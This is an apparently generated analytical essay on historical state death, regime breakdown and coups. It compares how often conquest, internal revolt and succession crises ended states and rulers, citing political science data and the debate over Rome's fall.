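These results support the view that conquest contributed to the deaths of small states, but they don't measure what share of those deaths it caused. The war variable records only whether a state was fighting anyone in a given period, so a state could be at war with one neighbour and pass to another by inheritance. Cederman and colleagues add that war and inheritance were often hard to separate, since many royal marriages formed part of peace treaties.

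### Conquest shares compared

The table shows conquest as a share of state deaths, counting each state once regardless of size. A share of the yearly hazard would also require the number of years each state was at risk. Blank cells mean there is no figure to report.

| Data | What counts as a death | Period | Deaths | Conquest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fazal's article, from study notes | Formal loss of foreign policy to another state | 1816–1992 | 50 | 70%, including occupations |
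| Fazal's book | The same, with a longer list of states | From 1816 | | |
| Butcher and Griffiths, all 482 states | End of autonomy or acknowledged sovereignty | 1816–2016 | | |
| Butcher and Griffiths, the 120 added entries | The same | 1816–1944 | 120 | |
| Lemke | End of a recognized or unrecognized state that governed territory | From 1810 | | |
| Cederman and colleagues | Disappearance from the map of Europe | 1490–1790 | | |

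## Why did the conquest of whole states become rare after 1945?

The 70% conquest share in Fazal's data combines two very different periods. In *The Return of Conquest?*, Fazal (2022) writes that from 1816 to 1945 a state disappeared from the map every three years on average, although there were only about a third as many states as now. About a quarter of all states died violently in those years. After 1945 the number of states roughly tripled and violent deaths nearly stopped.

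By a rough calculation, about 43 states would have died violently since 1945 if they had kept doing so at the old rate. About four did, and three of those later regained their independence. In the earlier period, one state died every three years among about 65, so each had about a 0.5% chance of dying in a given year. If 70% of the deaths were violent, the chance of a violent death was about 0.36%. There have been roughly 12,000 state-years since 1945 (a state-year is one state existing for one year), and 0.36% of 12,000 is about 43.

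### The deaths since 1945

| State | Year | What happened | Kind of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria | 1958 | merged with Egypt, left again in 1961 | union |
| Zanzibar | 1964 | merged with Tanganyika to form Tanzania | union |
| South Vietnam | 1975 | North Vietnam's army took Saigon | conquest |
| Kuwait | 1990 | Iraq annexed it, and a US-led coalition restored it in 1991 | conquest, later reversed |
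| South Yemen | 1990 | merged with North Yemen | union |
| East Germany | 1990 | joined West Germany | union |
| Soviet Union | 1991 | split into fifteen states | breakup, disputed as a death |
| Yugoslavia | 1991–92 | split into five states at first | breakup, disputed as a death |
| Czechoslovakia | 1992 | split into two states by agreement | breakup |
| Afghanistan | 2001 | a US-led invasion removed the Taliban | occupation |
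| Iraq | 2003 | a US-led invasion removed Saddam Hussein | occupation |

Four of these eleven deaths (36%) were violent. Only one of the four, South Vietnam's, was permanent, and it was partly a civil war, since both Vietnamese governments claimed to represent the whole country. If it is treated as a civil war, one could say that no widely recognized state has permanently died by foreign conquest since 1945. Lists based on diplomatic recognition leave out Hyderabad, which India's army took in 1948, and Tibet, which China took control of in 1950–51. Both had governed themselves, but few other countries treated them as sovereign.

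Fazal counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths but not as territorial conquests, because the United States wanted new governments in both countries and did not change their borders.

Some of the unions were less peaceful than the label suggests. South Yemen's leaders agreed to unite with the north in 1990, tried to secede in 1994 and lost the war that followed. East Germany's parliament voted to join West Germany, but only after mass protests had brought down the communist leadership and Moscow had declined to rescue it. The Correlates of War list also records West Germany and North Yemen as ending in 1990 and counts the unified Germany and Yemen as new states, although the unified Germany kept West Germany's constitution and the unified Yemen kept North Yemen's president.

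The Soviet Union is harder to classify. Fazal's book, as quoted in *what's the difference?* (2022), calls its end a dissolution, like Czechoslovakia's. The Correlates of War list has a single entry for Russia from 1816 to the present, including the Soviet period, so by that list, as by Butcher and Griffiths's rule, a state lost territory in 1991 but did not die. There is a good case for each view. Russia took over the Soviet seat on the UN Security Council and the Soviet nuclear arsenal, as a surviving state would. But Russia had also declared its own sovereignty against the Soviet government in 1990, and its leaders helped to abolish the union, which makes Russia look more like one of the republics that left.

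Yugoslavia raises the same problem. The Correlates of War list treats Serbia as its continuation, although the United Nations refused in 1992 to let Serbia and Montenegro automatically keep Yugoslavia's seat. If neither breakup counts as a death, the share of state deaths since 1945 that were violent rises from 36% to 44%.

### Smaller conquests

States still try to take land from each other. Using more comprehensive data, *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) finds that attempts to conquer entire states declined, while attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Altman's book *Taking Territory* finds the same pattern in 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024 (summarised by Dartmouth's Dickey Center, 2026).

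As conquests became smaller, the method also changed. Before 1945, challengers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory. Since then, they have more often seized a small area quickly and tried to avoid a war over it, a strategy known as the *fait accompli*. They increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no military garrison, where the other side has less reason to fight. They are still gambling that it won't, and Altman attributes many wars since 1945 to challengers who misjudged this.

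The land often seems to be worth little. Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that its material or ethnic value largely fails to explain these seizures, and that actors more often take territory "to be seen seizing it". They trace many attempts to officers seeking advancement. If they are right, some of the remaining danger from rivals starts in the attacking state's internal politics.

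### The norm against conquest

Fazal attributes the decline mainly to a norm against taking another state's territory by force. The Covenant of the League of Nations (1919) and the Kellogg-Briand Pact (1928), whose signatories renounced war as an instrument of national policy, contained early versions of this norm, but they did not stop Germany, Italy or Japan. The UN Charter repeated the ban in 1945, and this time the United States, the world's strongest power, wanted to enforce it. Newly independent states made similar commitments when they founded the Arab League and the Organization of African Unity.

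The best evidence for the norm comes from invaders who won but left the borders unchanged. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 and installed a friendlier government but claimed no Hungarian land. Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia in 1978, apart from a dispute over some islands. These invaders had already gone to war, so fear of starting one can't explain why they didn't annex the country. A norm can explain it, but so can convenience, because a client government may be easier to run than a hostile province.

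Lemke's chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) tests the norm's effect in the developing world and finds that state death became less likely after 1945 only for territorial contenders, which a norm between sovereign states should not cover. When he excluded developed countries from the data, he could not reproduce the decline for recognized states. This suggests that peace among richer countries may explain much of that decline.

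States also restrained themselves before 1945, if selectively. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, points out that European empires took no colonial territory from each other between 1815 and 1914, even as they brutally conquered non-European peoples. In 1898, Britain and France nearly fought over Fashoda, in what is now South Sudan, but they settled the dispute. The empires were heavily armed rivals with long colonial borders, and they had no UN or American enforcement to restrain them. They did have a set of legal rules, which they applied only to powers they considered civilized.

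Fazal describes a similar hierarchy. African and Asian states that had only commercial treaties with the colonial powers were more likely to die than states in Latin America and the Middle East that hosted those powers' consulates and embassies. The same empire could therefore threaten the survival of one state while posing little danger to another.

### Fear of war and nuclear weapons

Altman thinks the evidence for a norm against taking territory is weak. If states had accepted one, he reasons, small seizures should also have become rarer, but seizures of small, thinly populated and undefended places have not. He concludes that states avoid aggression likely to start a war, and that conquest declined because war did. Fazal gives more weight to the reverse effect, in which the norm reduced war by removing one of its main causes.

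His data count against a norm that applies equally to all territory. They are weaker evidence about whole states, because governments may enforce a norm mainly against its worst violations. Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, makes this point about Ukraine. Other countries reacted fairly weakly when Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and much more strongly when it attacked the entire country in 2022. An aggressor who expects that difference will prefer small seizures, but so will one who only fears war. The two explanations also overlap, because an aggressor's fear of war includes the fear that outsiders will join it to defend the norm.

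Nuclear weapons made war between great powers far more dangerous, and Fazal partly attributes the decline to them. But they can't explain all of it, since many states have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally that would use them on their behalf. Attitudes to war had also begun to change earlier. John Mueller, a political scientist, notes that serious European and American writers routinely praised war as noble and cleansing before 1914 and hardly ever did so after 1918. This change was not enough by itself to prevent the conquests of the Second World War.

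Nuclear weapons can also help a conqueror. An American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, but no coalition has sent troops to drive Russia out of Ukraine, and Russia's nuclear arsenal is one obvious reason.

### The profit of conquest

Conquest may also have stopped being profitable. Fazal notes that growing trade let countries obtain other states' resources without force. Trade doesn't fully explain why powerful countries leave small oil states alone, because a conqueror could easily extract and sell the oil. In *Crude Calculations*, Coe and Markowitz (2021) look instead at the would-be conqueror's productivity. In a highly productive economy, people sent to fight and occupy a foreign country could have produced more at home, so conquest means giving up more output. But higher productivity also helps a country conquer, presumably because a richer country can equip a better army.

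Iraq's annexation of Kuwait fits this account reasonably well. Iraq was much poorer than the great powers, was deeply in debt after its war with Iran, and stood to gain a lot of oil. But one case is weak support, and profit does little to explain the invasion of Ukraine, which Vladimir Putin justified by denying that the country was a real state.

It is hard to say how much each explanation contributed, because the UN Charter, nuclear weapons and American predominance all arrived in 1945. *Holding the World Together?* (Schultz 2025) explains that they make different predictions. If economic and technological change made conquest unattractive, it should stay rare unless the sources of wealth and military power change again. If conquest became rare because of the norm against it and American support for that norm, it could return once they weaken.

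### Conquest since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the first attempt in more than thirty years to conquer a whole recognized country, and it failed to capture Kyiv. Russia has had more success controlling parts of countries. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* lists Crimea, Luhansk and parts of Donetsk in Ukraine, Abkhazia and South Ossetia in Georgia, and Transnistria in Moldova among the areas Russia has gained or kept under its control since 2008.

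Fazal argued in March 2025 that the norm was crumbling, but she did not predict an immediate return to the conquest of whole states. She expected land grabs as large as Russia's to stay rare for now, and small ones to do more of the damage. Her example was Azerbaijan's takeover of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023, which drew little international response. If the norm keeps eroding, she thinks buffer states such as Mongolia, Nepal and Bhutan could eventually be in danger. She also thinks the norm still has some force, because aggressors still make excuses. By claiming that Ukraine was never a real state, Putin at least concedes that conquering a real one would need a better justification.

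US support for the ban on annexation has become less certain. Donald Trump has talked of making Canada the 51st state and has refused to rule out force in pursuing his territorial aims. In an interview with Columbia Law School, the legal scholar Monica Hakimi said that growing doubt about whether the United States would defend existing borders puts the ban "at systemic risk".

Schultz is more optimistic about most borders. By his estimate, 80% of pairs of neighbouring states in 2025 had never had a territorial dispute or had settled their latest one at least twenty years earlier. Another 7%, or 24 pairs, had an active dispute that had involved military force in the past two decades. New disputes become very rare once a border has been quiet for about twenty years. Some of this stability doesn't depend on the United States. No settled border in Latin America came back into dispute during the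 Second World War, when conquest was spreading elsewhere.

Given these figures, a sudden return to the nineteenth-century rate of state death is unlikely. The figures are less reassuring about the states most at risk, because one great power could conquer several weak neighbours without unsettling borders on other continents. Scholars writing in 2025 and 2026 have mostly discussed threats and seizures of part of a state's territory, and Altman's book still finds that large-scale conquest has waned.

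### How the conquest share changed

The table below applies the rough hazards to both periods. The figures for lasting a thousand years rest on the unrealistic assumption that each period's hazard continues unchanged.

| | 1816–1945 | Since 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly hazard of violent death | 0.36% | 0.03% |
| Yearly hazard of other state deaths | 0.15% | 0.06% |
| Violent share of the hazard | 70% | 36% |
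| Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 0.6% | 40% |
| The same with no violent deaths | 22% | 55% |

Removing violent death would have multiplied a state's chance of lasting a thousand years by more than thirty in the earlier period, but would have raised it by less than half since 1945. The percentages in the second column are based on only eleven deaths, so a few more or fewer could change them substantially, but the fall in violent death is far too large to be explained by how deaths were coded. The hazard of other deaths also fell, perhaps because fewer states joined unions under the threat of invasion.

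Conquest of whole states became rare after 1945 even though states still had rivals. There were more states than ever, and several had armies that could have overrun most of their neighbours. The danger depended on whether strong states thought conquest was permissible, safe and profitable, and their views changed within a few decades. The share of state deaths caused by conquest in one era therefore can't show how much institutions in general would gain from having no rivals. Using the nineteenth-century share would overstate the gain for a guardian, because most modern states have largely escaped conquest while still having rivals.

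## How often were governments and dynasties overthrown from within?

Djuve and colleagues record twelve coups in Haiti before the United States occupied it in 1915. By Fazal's definition, only the occupation was a state death, so conquest caused 100% of Haiti's state deaths in those years. If we count the ends of governments instead, a foreign power caused one of thirteen, or 8%.

Regimes have ended far more often than states. The Historical Regimes Data, compiled by Djuve and colleagues, now covers more than 2,000 regimes in 197 polities, including colonies, since 1789. In the 2018 version, roughly 1,730 of 1,900 regimes had broken down by 2016, and between 80 and 180 regimes existed at any one time. On average, then, somewhere between 4% and 10% of regimes broke down each year. By comparison, about 0.5% of states died each year from 1816 to 1945.

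The risk to regimes also varied a lot over time. In 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe, about a fifth of all regimes in the data broke down. Between 1880 and the First World War, only 1–5% did so each year.

### What ended regimes

The coders chose among thirteen ways for a regime to end, with a fourteenth code for regimes that still exist. They listed every process that contributed to a breakdown and picked the most important one, which is the one counted here. The largest category is a mixed one for changes that the regime's own leaders guided, such as a planned move from monarchy to republic. Military coups are almost as frequent, and together with coups by palace factions and party members, they are the most common way for a regime to end.

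Foreign powers appear in two categories, defeat in an interstate war and other foreign intervention. A chart of all the endings seems to rank the categories by frequency, which allows a rough estimate of the foreign share. About 170 regimes still existed in 2016, and that group ranks just below defeat in war and just above foreign intervention. War therefore ended at least 170 regimes (10% of breakdowns), and intervention ended at most 170. Three internal categories were each more common than war, so war and intervention together can't account for more than about a third of breakdowns.

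Djuve and colleagues also give the main cause of every breakdown in five countries. I counted them as follows.

| Country | Breakdowns | Lost war or foreign intervention | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia | 17 | 7 | 41% |
| France | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| China | 18 | 4 | 22% |
| Mexico | 41 | 2 | 5% |
| Russia | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| All five | 96 | 17 | 18% |

Of the other 79 breakdowns, incumbents guided 32, coups caused 20, popular uprisings 12, civil wars 6 and other causes 9. The five countries are not a random sample of the world, and Mexico supplies two fifths of the cases. Without Mexico, the foreign share rises to 27%. The shares with and without Mexico both fall within the chart's range, so a fifth is a reasonable guess for the whole collection.

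Foreign powers probably ended regimes more often than they ended states, even though they caused a smaller share of regime deaths than of state deaths. If about 6% of regimes ended each year, and foreign powers caused 18% of those endings, then foreign powers ended about 1.1% of regimes a year. That is three times the 0.36% yearly rate of violent state death before 1945. The foreign share of regime deaths looks small because regimes also faced so many internal dangers.

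The share must also have varied over time, because wars and coups were most common at different times. Breakdowns from interstate war peaked in the Napoleonic period and around the end of the Second World War, with smaller peaks in the 1860s and 1870s and after the First World War. Coups were frequent in the 1840s and 1850s, in the 1930s, and most of all in the 1960s and 1970s.

The cause of a breakdown is also partly a matter of judgement. To test the coding, a second researcher independently coded six Latin American countries, most of them hard cases. This coder matched both the date and the cause for 39 of the original 52 regimes, and the date but not the cause for another five. The two coders therefore disagreed about the cause in roughly one in nine of the cases where they agreed on the date.

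### Changes that incumbents made themselves

Many of the changes incumbents guided were hardly failures. Giving women the vote counts as the end of a regime if the country already held genuine multi-party elections, because it changes who selects the leaders. A colony's negotiated independence can count too. *Regime Transitions Revisited* (Djuve, 2021) groups three kinds of change under incumbent-led transitions: liberalisation, restructuring that leaves the country about as democratic as before, and self-coups, in which leaders remove the limits on their own power. Its examples include Charles de Gaulle becoming president of the French Fifth Republic in 1959 and the 1996 constitutional amendments with which Alexander Lukashenko consolidated his personal rule in Belarus.

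If we leave out all 32 incumbent-led changes in the five countries, the foreign share rises from 18% to 27%. But that excludes too many, since leaders often change the rules because they fear losing power altogether. In Zambia, President Kenneth Kaunda allowed multi-party elections in 1991 after years of economic crisis and growing opposition. *Citizen Action and Elite Responses* (Djuve and Knutsen, 2025) describes how mass movements can push incumbents either to democratise before the threat grows or to use the unrest to change the regime in their own favour.

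Knutsen and Djuve found in *Economic Crisis and Regime Transitions from Within* that crises made incumbent-led changes more likely, but only self-coups and other changes that did not liberalise the regime. Kaunda's choice was therefore less typical than that of Alberto Fujimori, who was elected president of Peru during a deep economic crisis and carried out a self-coup in 1992.

Self-coups matter here because the institution fails while its leader stays in place, so a count of overthrown rulers would miss them. Incumbent-led changes have not become rarer, and according to Djuve they have made up more than half of all regime transitions since the mid-1990s.

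### How rulers lost power

The foreign share falls further when the unit is a single ruler. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. This excludes leaders who died naturally, lost an election or handed over power under the regime's own rules. For 303 of them he could establish how they fell:

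| How the leader fell | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik counts any forced removal of a leader by regime insiders as a coup. This includes cases where colleagues pushed a leader out, as with Nikita Khrushchev in the Soviet Union in 1964, and cases where officers overthrew one, as with Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana in 1966. Coups still dominate if we exclude leaders who lasted less than a year, who might have been unusually easy to remove.

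Some of these coups had foreign help, but each is labeled only as a coup. South Vietnamese generals overthrew and killed Ngo Dinh Diem in 1963 after American officials told them that the United States would not try to stop them. The generals still had to act, but foreign powers probably contributed to somewhat more than 5% of dictators' falls.

Autocratic regimes often survive the loss of a leader. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* reports that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War also ended the regime. Leaders lasted about seven years on average before being ousted, and regimes lasted about twice as long. The gap varies by type of regime. In monarchies, the yearly risk of losing power was about 5% for the ruler and 2% for the regime, while in military dictatorships it was 16–20% for the ruler and 13% for the regime.

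The next table compares the foreign share for each unit.

| What ended | Data | Period | Endings | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | Fazal, from study notes | 1816–1992 | 50 | 70% |
| States | Deaths since 1945 | 1945 onwards | 11 | 36% |
| Regimes in five countries | Djuve and colleagues | 1789–2017 | 96 | 18% |
| Authoritarian rulers who fell irregularly | Svolik | 1946–2008 | 303 | 5% |

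Part of the drop from 70% to 5% comes from the change of period, since conquest was already rare by the time Svolik's count begins. But the contrast remains even since 1945, with foreign powers causing 36% of state deaths and 5% of dictators' irregular exits. In absolute numbers, though, foreign powers removed sixteen dictators and violently ended only four states. How much of the historical danger came from rivals therefore depends heavily on whether a guardian would be more like a state, a regime or a ruler.

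Comparisons like these also depend on how a data set codes annexation. QoG's *Regime Failure*, a codebook entry for the data on autocracies, has one code for foreign invasion and another for cases in which the state ceases to exist or loses control of most of its territory. Counting only the invasion code as foreign could miss a regime that ended because a neighbour absorbed the whole country.

Evidence on earlier rulers is thinner, but it also suggests that rulers fell more often than states did. Manuel Eisner's *Killing Kings* (2011) covers the deaths of 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800. About 22% died violently, including about 15% who were murdered. The risk of murder was roughly 1% for each year on the throne, three times the 0.33% yearly hazard used as a baseline for large premodern states. The murder count includes some kings killed by foreign enemies,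 and it leaves out the many who lost their thrones but survived.

Seshat, which now records about 3,450 transfers of power in 264 polities, may make a much broader comparison possible. Its researchers code whether the old ruler was overthrown or assassinated, and whether the change involved a conflict within the elite, a military revolt, a popular uprising, a separatist rebellion, an external invasion or external interference. One transfer can have several codes. The removal of Razia, the sultan of Delhi, in 1240, for example, is coded as both intra-elite conflict and military revolt. To calculate the share due to invasion, an analyst would have to decide how to count transfers with both foreign and internal causes.

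The codes can also omit foreign involvement. In 630 the Persian general Shahrbaraz killed the child king Ardashir III and took his throne. Seshat codes this as a military revolt and an assassination, with no external interference, although the Byzantine emperor Heraclius had supported Shahrbaraz's bid for power.

### Why the ruler's allies remove him

The people who guard a ruler are the best placed to remove him, because they are armed and close to him. In 1801 a group of Russian officers and nobles killed Tsar Paul I, and his son Alexander took the throne. Djuve and colleagues code this as a military coup that ended the regime, though the dynasty and the state survived.

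A ruler could try to prevent this by giving his allies enough to keep them loyal. Svolik explains why such bargains often fail:

1. No dictator controls a country alone, so he shares power with generals, officials and party leaders.
2. No court or other independent authority can force either side to keep the bargain, and either side may use violence.
3. The allies' only real protection against a dictator who takes more than his share is the threat to overthrow him.
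4. A coup may fail, so the allies will tolerate a small loss of power rather than risk one.
5. Each small loss leaves them weaker, which makes the next one harder to resist.

Suppose a general's position is worth 10 to him. A successful coup would raise it to 20, a failed one would leave him with nothing, and he has a 40% chance of success. The coup is then worth 8 on average, so he stays loyal. The dictator could reduce the position's value to 9 and the general would still stay loyal. If the dictator did this by taking away one of the general's regiments, the chance of success might fall to 35%. A coup would then be worth only 7, and the dictator could safely take more. A general who foresees this has a reason to strike at the beginning, before his chances fall.

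A dictator's allies may stage a coup even when he has no plan to take more power, because they usually can't see everything he does and may mistake a harmless appointment for the first step against them. Svolik argues that formal institutions reduce this danger. If a ruling committee meets regularly and follows known rules, its members learn more about what the dictator is doing, and they can all see when the rules are broken. Svolik's example is the Chinese leadership after Deng Xiaoping's reforms. A committee can't enforce an agreement to share power by itself, so it helps only while its members still have enough power to respond when the rules are broken.

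A few dictators win this contest completely. Stalin began as one leader among several and ended with unchecked power over every Soviet official, and Fidel Castro ruled Cuba for about half a century. Once a dictator has this much power, his inner circle is no longer his main danger, but he still faces other risks. Stalin died of a stroke, a popular uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi, and a foreign invasion brought down Saddam Hussein.

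The 68% in Svolik's count therefore reflects how many dictators had weak control over their allies. It could change with new institutions, better surveillance or a foreign threat that made a coup more or less attractive.

### Why successions are dangerous

When nobody knows who will succeed a ruler, even supporters who trust him can't be sure that anyone will reward their loyalty after he dies, and some may join a plot before his health fails. Naming an heir reassures them, but it also gives the heir followers of his own and a reason to want the throne early. Political scientists call this the crown-prince problem.

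Primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, reduces both dangers. Everyone knows who the heir is, and he is usually young enough to wait. Some early Polish and Russian principalities instead gave the throne to the dynasty's eldest surviving male. That rule also identified an heir, but he was often a brother of about the ruler's age, who might die before the ruler if he waited.

Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell's *Delivering Stability* (2014) examines primogeniture using data on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Monarchs were deposed less often in states that practised primogeniture than in states with other succession rules. By 1801, every European monarchy had either adopted primogeniture or fallen to foreign enemies. Poland, which elected its kings until the partitions, was one of those that fell. The states that adopted primogeniture may have been more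 stable for other reasons, so the comparison can't show how much the rule itself contributed.

The pattern extends beyond Europe. *Storm from the Steppes* (Smith 2025) uses data on more than 300 Eurasian dynasties between 1000 and 1799. Rulers reigned for just over 15 years on average where sons normally succeeded their fathers, and for about 6 years where they did not. Some of that gap reflects age rather than security, because a son usually comes to the throne younger than a brother or an elected general and so has longer to live.

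Smith also cites research by the political scientist Yuhua Wang, who found that Chinese emperors had longer and safer reigns than medieval and early modern European rulers. Wang attributes this to emperors having more eligible sons, which made them less likely to die without an heir. Having many sons could also have produced many claimants to the throne, so the advantage held only if the emperor designated one of them as heir.

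Foreign rivals shaped how dynasties handled succession. Smith argues that in the parts of Eurasia exposed to cavalry armies from Inner Asia, a dynasty needed an experienced adult commander more than an orderly succession. Dynasties there tended to let relatives compete for the throne, and the winners were often good soldiers whose reigns were short and insecure. Rulers about 2,000 kilometres from Inner Asia reigned roughly 50% longer than those within it. Distance from Inner Asia is also correlated with climate, wealth and other factors, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. If Smith is right, many of the overthrows counted as internal by their immediate cause happened under conditions that foreign armies had helped to create.

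Kokkonen and Sundell (2020), in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, used the natural deaths of monarchs to test whether successions cause civil wars. Simply checking whether civil wars follow successions would be misleading, because a kingdom that is already falling apart is more likely to depose its king, and the civil war might have happened anyway. When a king dies of a fever, the timing has little to do with politics, so if civil wars cluster after such deaths, the succession is probably the reason.

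One study combined the fates of monarchs in 28 European states over 800 years with a new list of civil wars, and found that successions substantially increased the risk of civil war. Hereditary rules such as primogeniture reduced this risk, and wars of succession declined drastically as hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones. The design is imperfect because courtiers could often see that an old king was dying and start to gather troops. But it gives better evidence of cause and effect than the counts of overthrown rulers do, and it concerns a danger that requires no foreign enemy.

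In England, for example, Henry I's only legitimate son drowned in 1120, and Henry made his barons swear to accept his daughter Matilda as his heir. When Henry died in 1135, his nephew Stephen took the throne instead, and the two sides fought for most of the next two decades. England survived as a kingdom, so a list of state deaths would not include the war.

### Why revolts are rare and sudden

People outside the elite face a different obstacle. Millions may want a ruler gone, but the first few to protest are easy to arrest, so each person has a reason to wait for the others. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this with an imaginary crowd of a hundred people. One will riot whatever the others do, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to ninety-nine. The first person starts, and each new rioter brings in the next until all hundred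 are rioting. But if the person who needed one other rioter needs two instead, the first person riots alone.

The two crowds are almost equally angry, but one overthrows the government and the other produces a single arrest. This is one reason revolts are hard to predict from the level of discontent, and why a regime can look secure shortly before it falls. A public event can therefore matter even if it makes nobody angrier, because it lets people see how many others are ready to act. A sudden economic crisis can work the same way.

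Romania's dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu unintentionally provided such an event in December 1989. After riots in the city of Timișoara, his government called a rally in Bucharest to condemn them, and about 100,000 people came. The crowd turned against him and the protests spread across the country. Within three days the army had stopped using force against the protesters, and soldiers had arrested him. They executed him soon afterwards. Svolik uses this as an example of a popular uprising, but it also depended on people inside the regime, since the army could have kept shooting. Many uprisings succeed only when the ruler's guards stop protecting him, so it is sometimes hard to tell a revolt from a coup.

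Poverty makes breakdown through an uprising more likely. In the statistical models of Djuve and colleagues, a country with twice the income of another had about 37% lower odds of losing its regime to an uprising, other things equal. Income had no clear connection with breakdown through coups or interstate war. The war estimates rest on far fewer observations than the others, and average income is only one measure of a regime's strength before an invasion. The lack of a link for war is therefore only weak evidence that foreign armies threatened rich and poor regimes alike.

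## When an invader brings down a weakened empire, what caused its fall?

To count the ends of states by cause, a researcher has to choose a main cause for each one. Historians often can't agree on the main cause when a foreign army attacked a state that internal conflict had already weakened, as in the falls of the Western Roman Empire, Ming China and Sasanian Persia.

### The Western Roman Empire

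In 376 a large group of Goths crossed the Danube into Roman territory. Two years later they killed the emperor Valens at Adrianople and destroyed most of his field army. Vandals, Alans and Sueves crossed the Rhine around 406. Goths sacked Rome in 410, and the Vandals took Carthage in 439. In 476 Odoacer, the commander of the army in Italy, deposed the young emperor Romulus and sent the western regalia to Constantinople, where the eastern half of the empire carried on.

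The German historian Alexander Demandt listed 210 proposed reasons for Rome's fall, according to *Why Did Rome Fall?*, a History Today feature by Lea Niccolai and three other historians. Much of the current debate is about two of them, invasion and civil war.

Peter Heather and Bryan Ward-Perkins put more weight on invasion. In older accounts, the invaders brought down an empire whose economy was already failing. From the 1970s, archaeologists tested this by dating rural settlements from pottery that modern ploughs had brought to the surface. In most provinces, they found more rural settlements in the fourth century than at any other time under Roman rule. A 2006 History & Policy essay concludes that economic collapse can't explain the political crisis that followed. More settlements don't prove that individual peasants were better off, but they suggest that total output was high.

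Heather, in *Visigoths and the fall of Rome*, describes a cycle instead:

1. The empire taxed farmland to pay for a professional army.
2. Invaders defeated parts of that army and ravaged or occupied the land.
3. The damaged provinces paid little tax and the occupied ones paid none, so the government could not replace its losses.
4. The weaker army then lost more land.

His main evidence is the *Notitia Dignitatum*, a register of Roman offices and military units that includes a list of the western army from about 420. The historian A. H. M. Jones used this list to show that the West had lost 40% of its field army units in the previous twenty-five years. The government filled the gaps by reclassifying frontier garrisons instead of recruiting new troops. Surviving laws suggest that emperors commonly cut taxes by up to 90%, for five years or more, in areas that had seen fighting. The Vandals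 then took the West's richest provinces, in North Africa.

Other historians stress how often Romans fought each other. In *Made Tyrants by the Victory of Others* (2018), Omissi counts civil wars between rival emperors in 48 of the 142 years from 284 to 425. Fifty-four men claimed the title of Augustus in that period, and fellow Romans killed 39 of them or drove them to suicide. He argues in *Civil war and the end of the Roman Empire* (2022) that these wars, more than the invasions, caused the western empire's collapse.

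Adrian Goldsworthy reached a similar conclusion in *How Rome Fell*. Wilson (2009), in a review of the book, quotes him as saying that from 217 until the western collapse there were only a handful of periods as long as ten years without a new civil war. The winner's gains came from other Romans, and a long campaign could ruin the provinces where the armies fought.

Halsall (2017), in *Barbarian Migrations and the birth of medieval Europe*, explains how civil war let invaders into the Roman Empire. Emperors dealt with Roman rivals before barbarian kings because the rivals commanded better armies. In 394 the eastern emperor Theodosius destroyed the western field army at the river Frigidus while suppressing a usurper. He died a few months later and left the empire to two young sons, whose courts quarrelled. Halsall writes that few Roman troops seem to have been at the Rhine when the Vandals and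 their allies reached it, apparently because commanders had withdrawn them for civil wars. Usurpers from Britain and Gaul then fought the government and each other for about eight years.

### What the historians disagree about

The 40% loss fits both accounts. A list of surviving units can't show who destroyed the missing ones, and western armies fought both barbarians and each other in those years. The battle of the Frigidus came just before the twenty-five years began, so the figure may not include its casualties.

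Historians also disagree about who counts as an invader. Heather emphasises that nearly all the groups who crossed the frontier between about 375 and 420 did so without permission. Halsall replies that by 440 most of the so-called barbarian leaders had grown up inside the empire. He argues that they mostly wanted high commands and marriages into the imperial family, and settled for being kings when they failed to get them. He sees much of the fifth-century fighting as a contest between factions of the same empire. It is similarly hard to say whether Lemke's territorial contenders count as invaders.

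Each side also argues that its own cause produced the other's. Halsall argues that the western court, absorbed in its own intrigues, neglected the gifts and alliances that had kept friendly rulers in power beyond the frontier. Those rulers lost power to rivals, the Huns filled the resulting power vacuum, and the losers fled into Roman territory. In his earlier book, *Barbarian Migrations and the Roman West*, he concludes that the fall of the empire produced the migrations, "not vice versa". If he is right, a more stable Roman government would have faced fewer invaders.

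Heather's chain of causes starts in the third century, when the Sasanian dynasty made Persia a much stronger enemy. As he explains in a 2005 dialogue with Ward-Perkins, *The Fall of Rome*, about a third of Rome's forces then had to stay in the east, and the empire needed more than one emperor to control its distant armies. Sharing power led to rivalry and civil war. On his account, a foreign power therefore partly caused Rome's internal conflict. Goldsworthy thinks historians exaggerate Persia's strength, since no Persian army was ever likely to reach Italy, but a rival that can't conquer an empire can still force it to spend heavily.

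The eastern empire's survival shows that neither Roman institutions nor a major invasion made collapse inevitable. The East had the same institutions as the West and lasted for centuries longer, even though the Goths won their greatest victory against it, at Adrianople. Ward-Perkins credits geography for the East's survival. A narrow stretch of sea separated the barbarians in the Balkans from its richest provinces, in Asia Minor and the Near East, while the West had no such barrier in front of Gaul or Spain.

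The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Heather accepts that the invaders could not have overwhelmed every empire in Rome's place, and that Rome's political and economic limits made their success possible. Goldsworthy accepts that barbarians may well have "murdered" the empire, but adds that long decay had left it vulnerable. Both could therefore agree that the West would have survived the fifth century if either the invasions or the weakness had been absent, and still disagree about which to call the cause.

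### But-for causes

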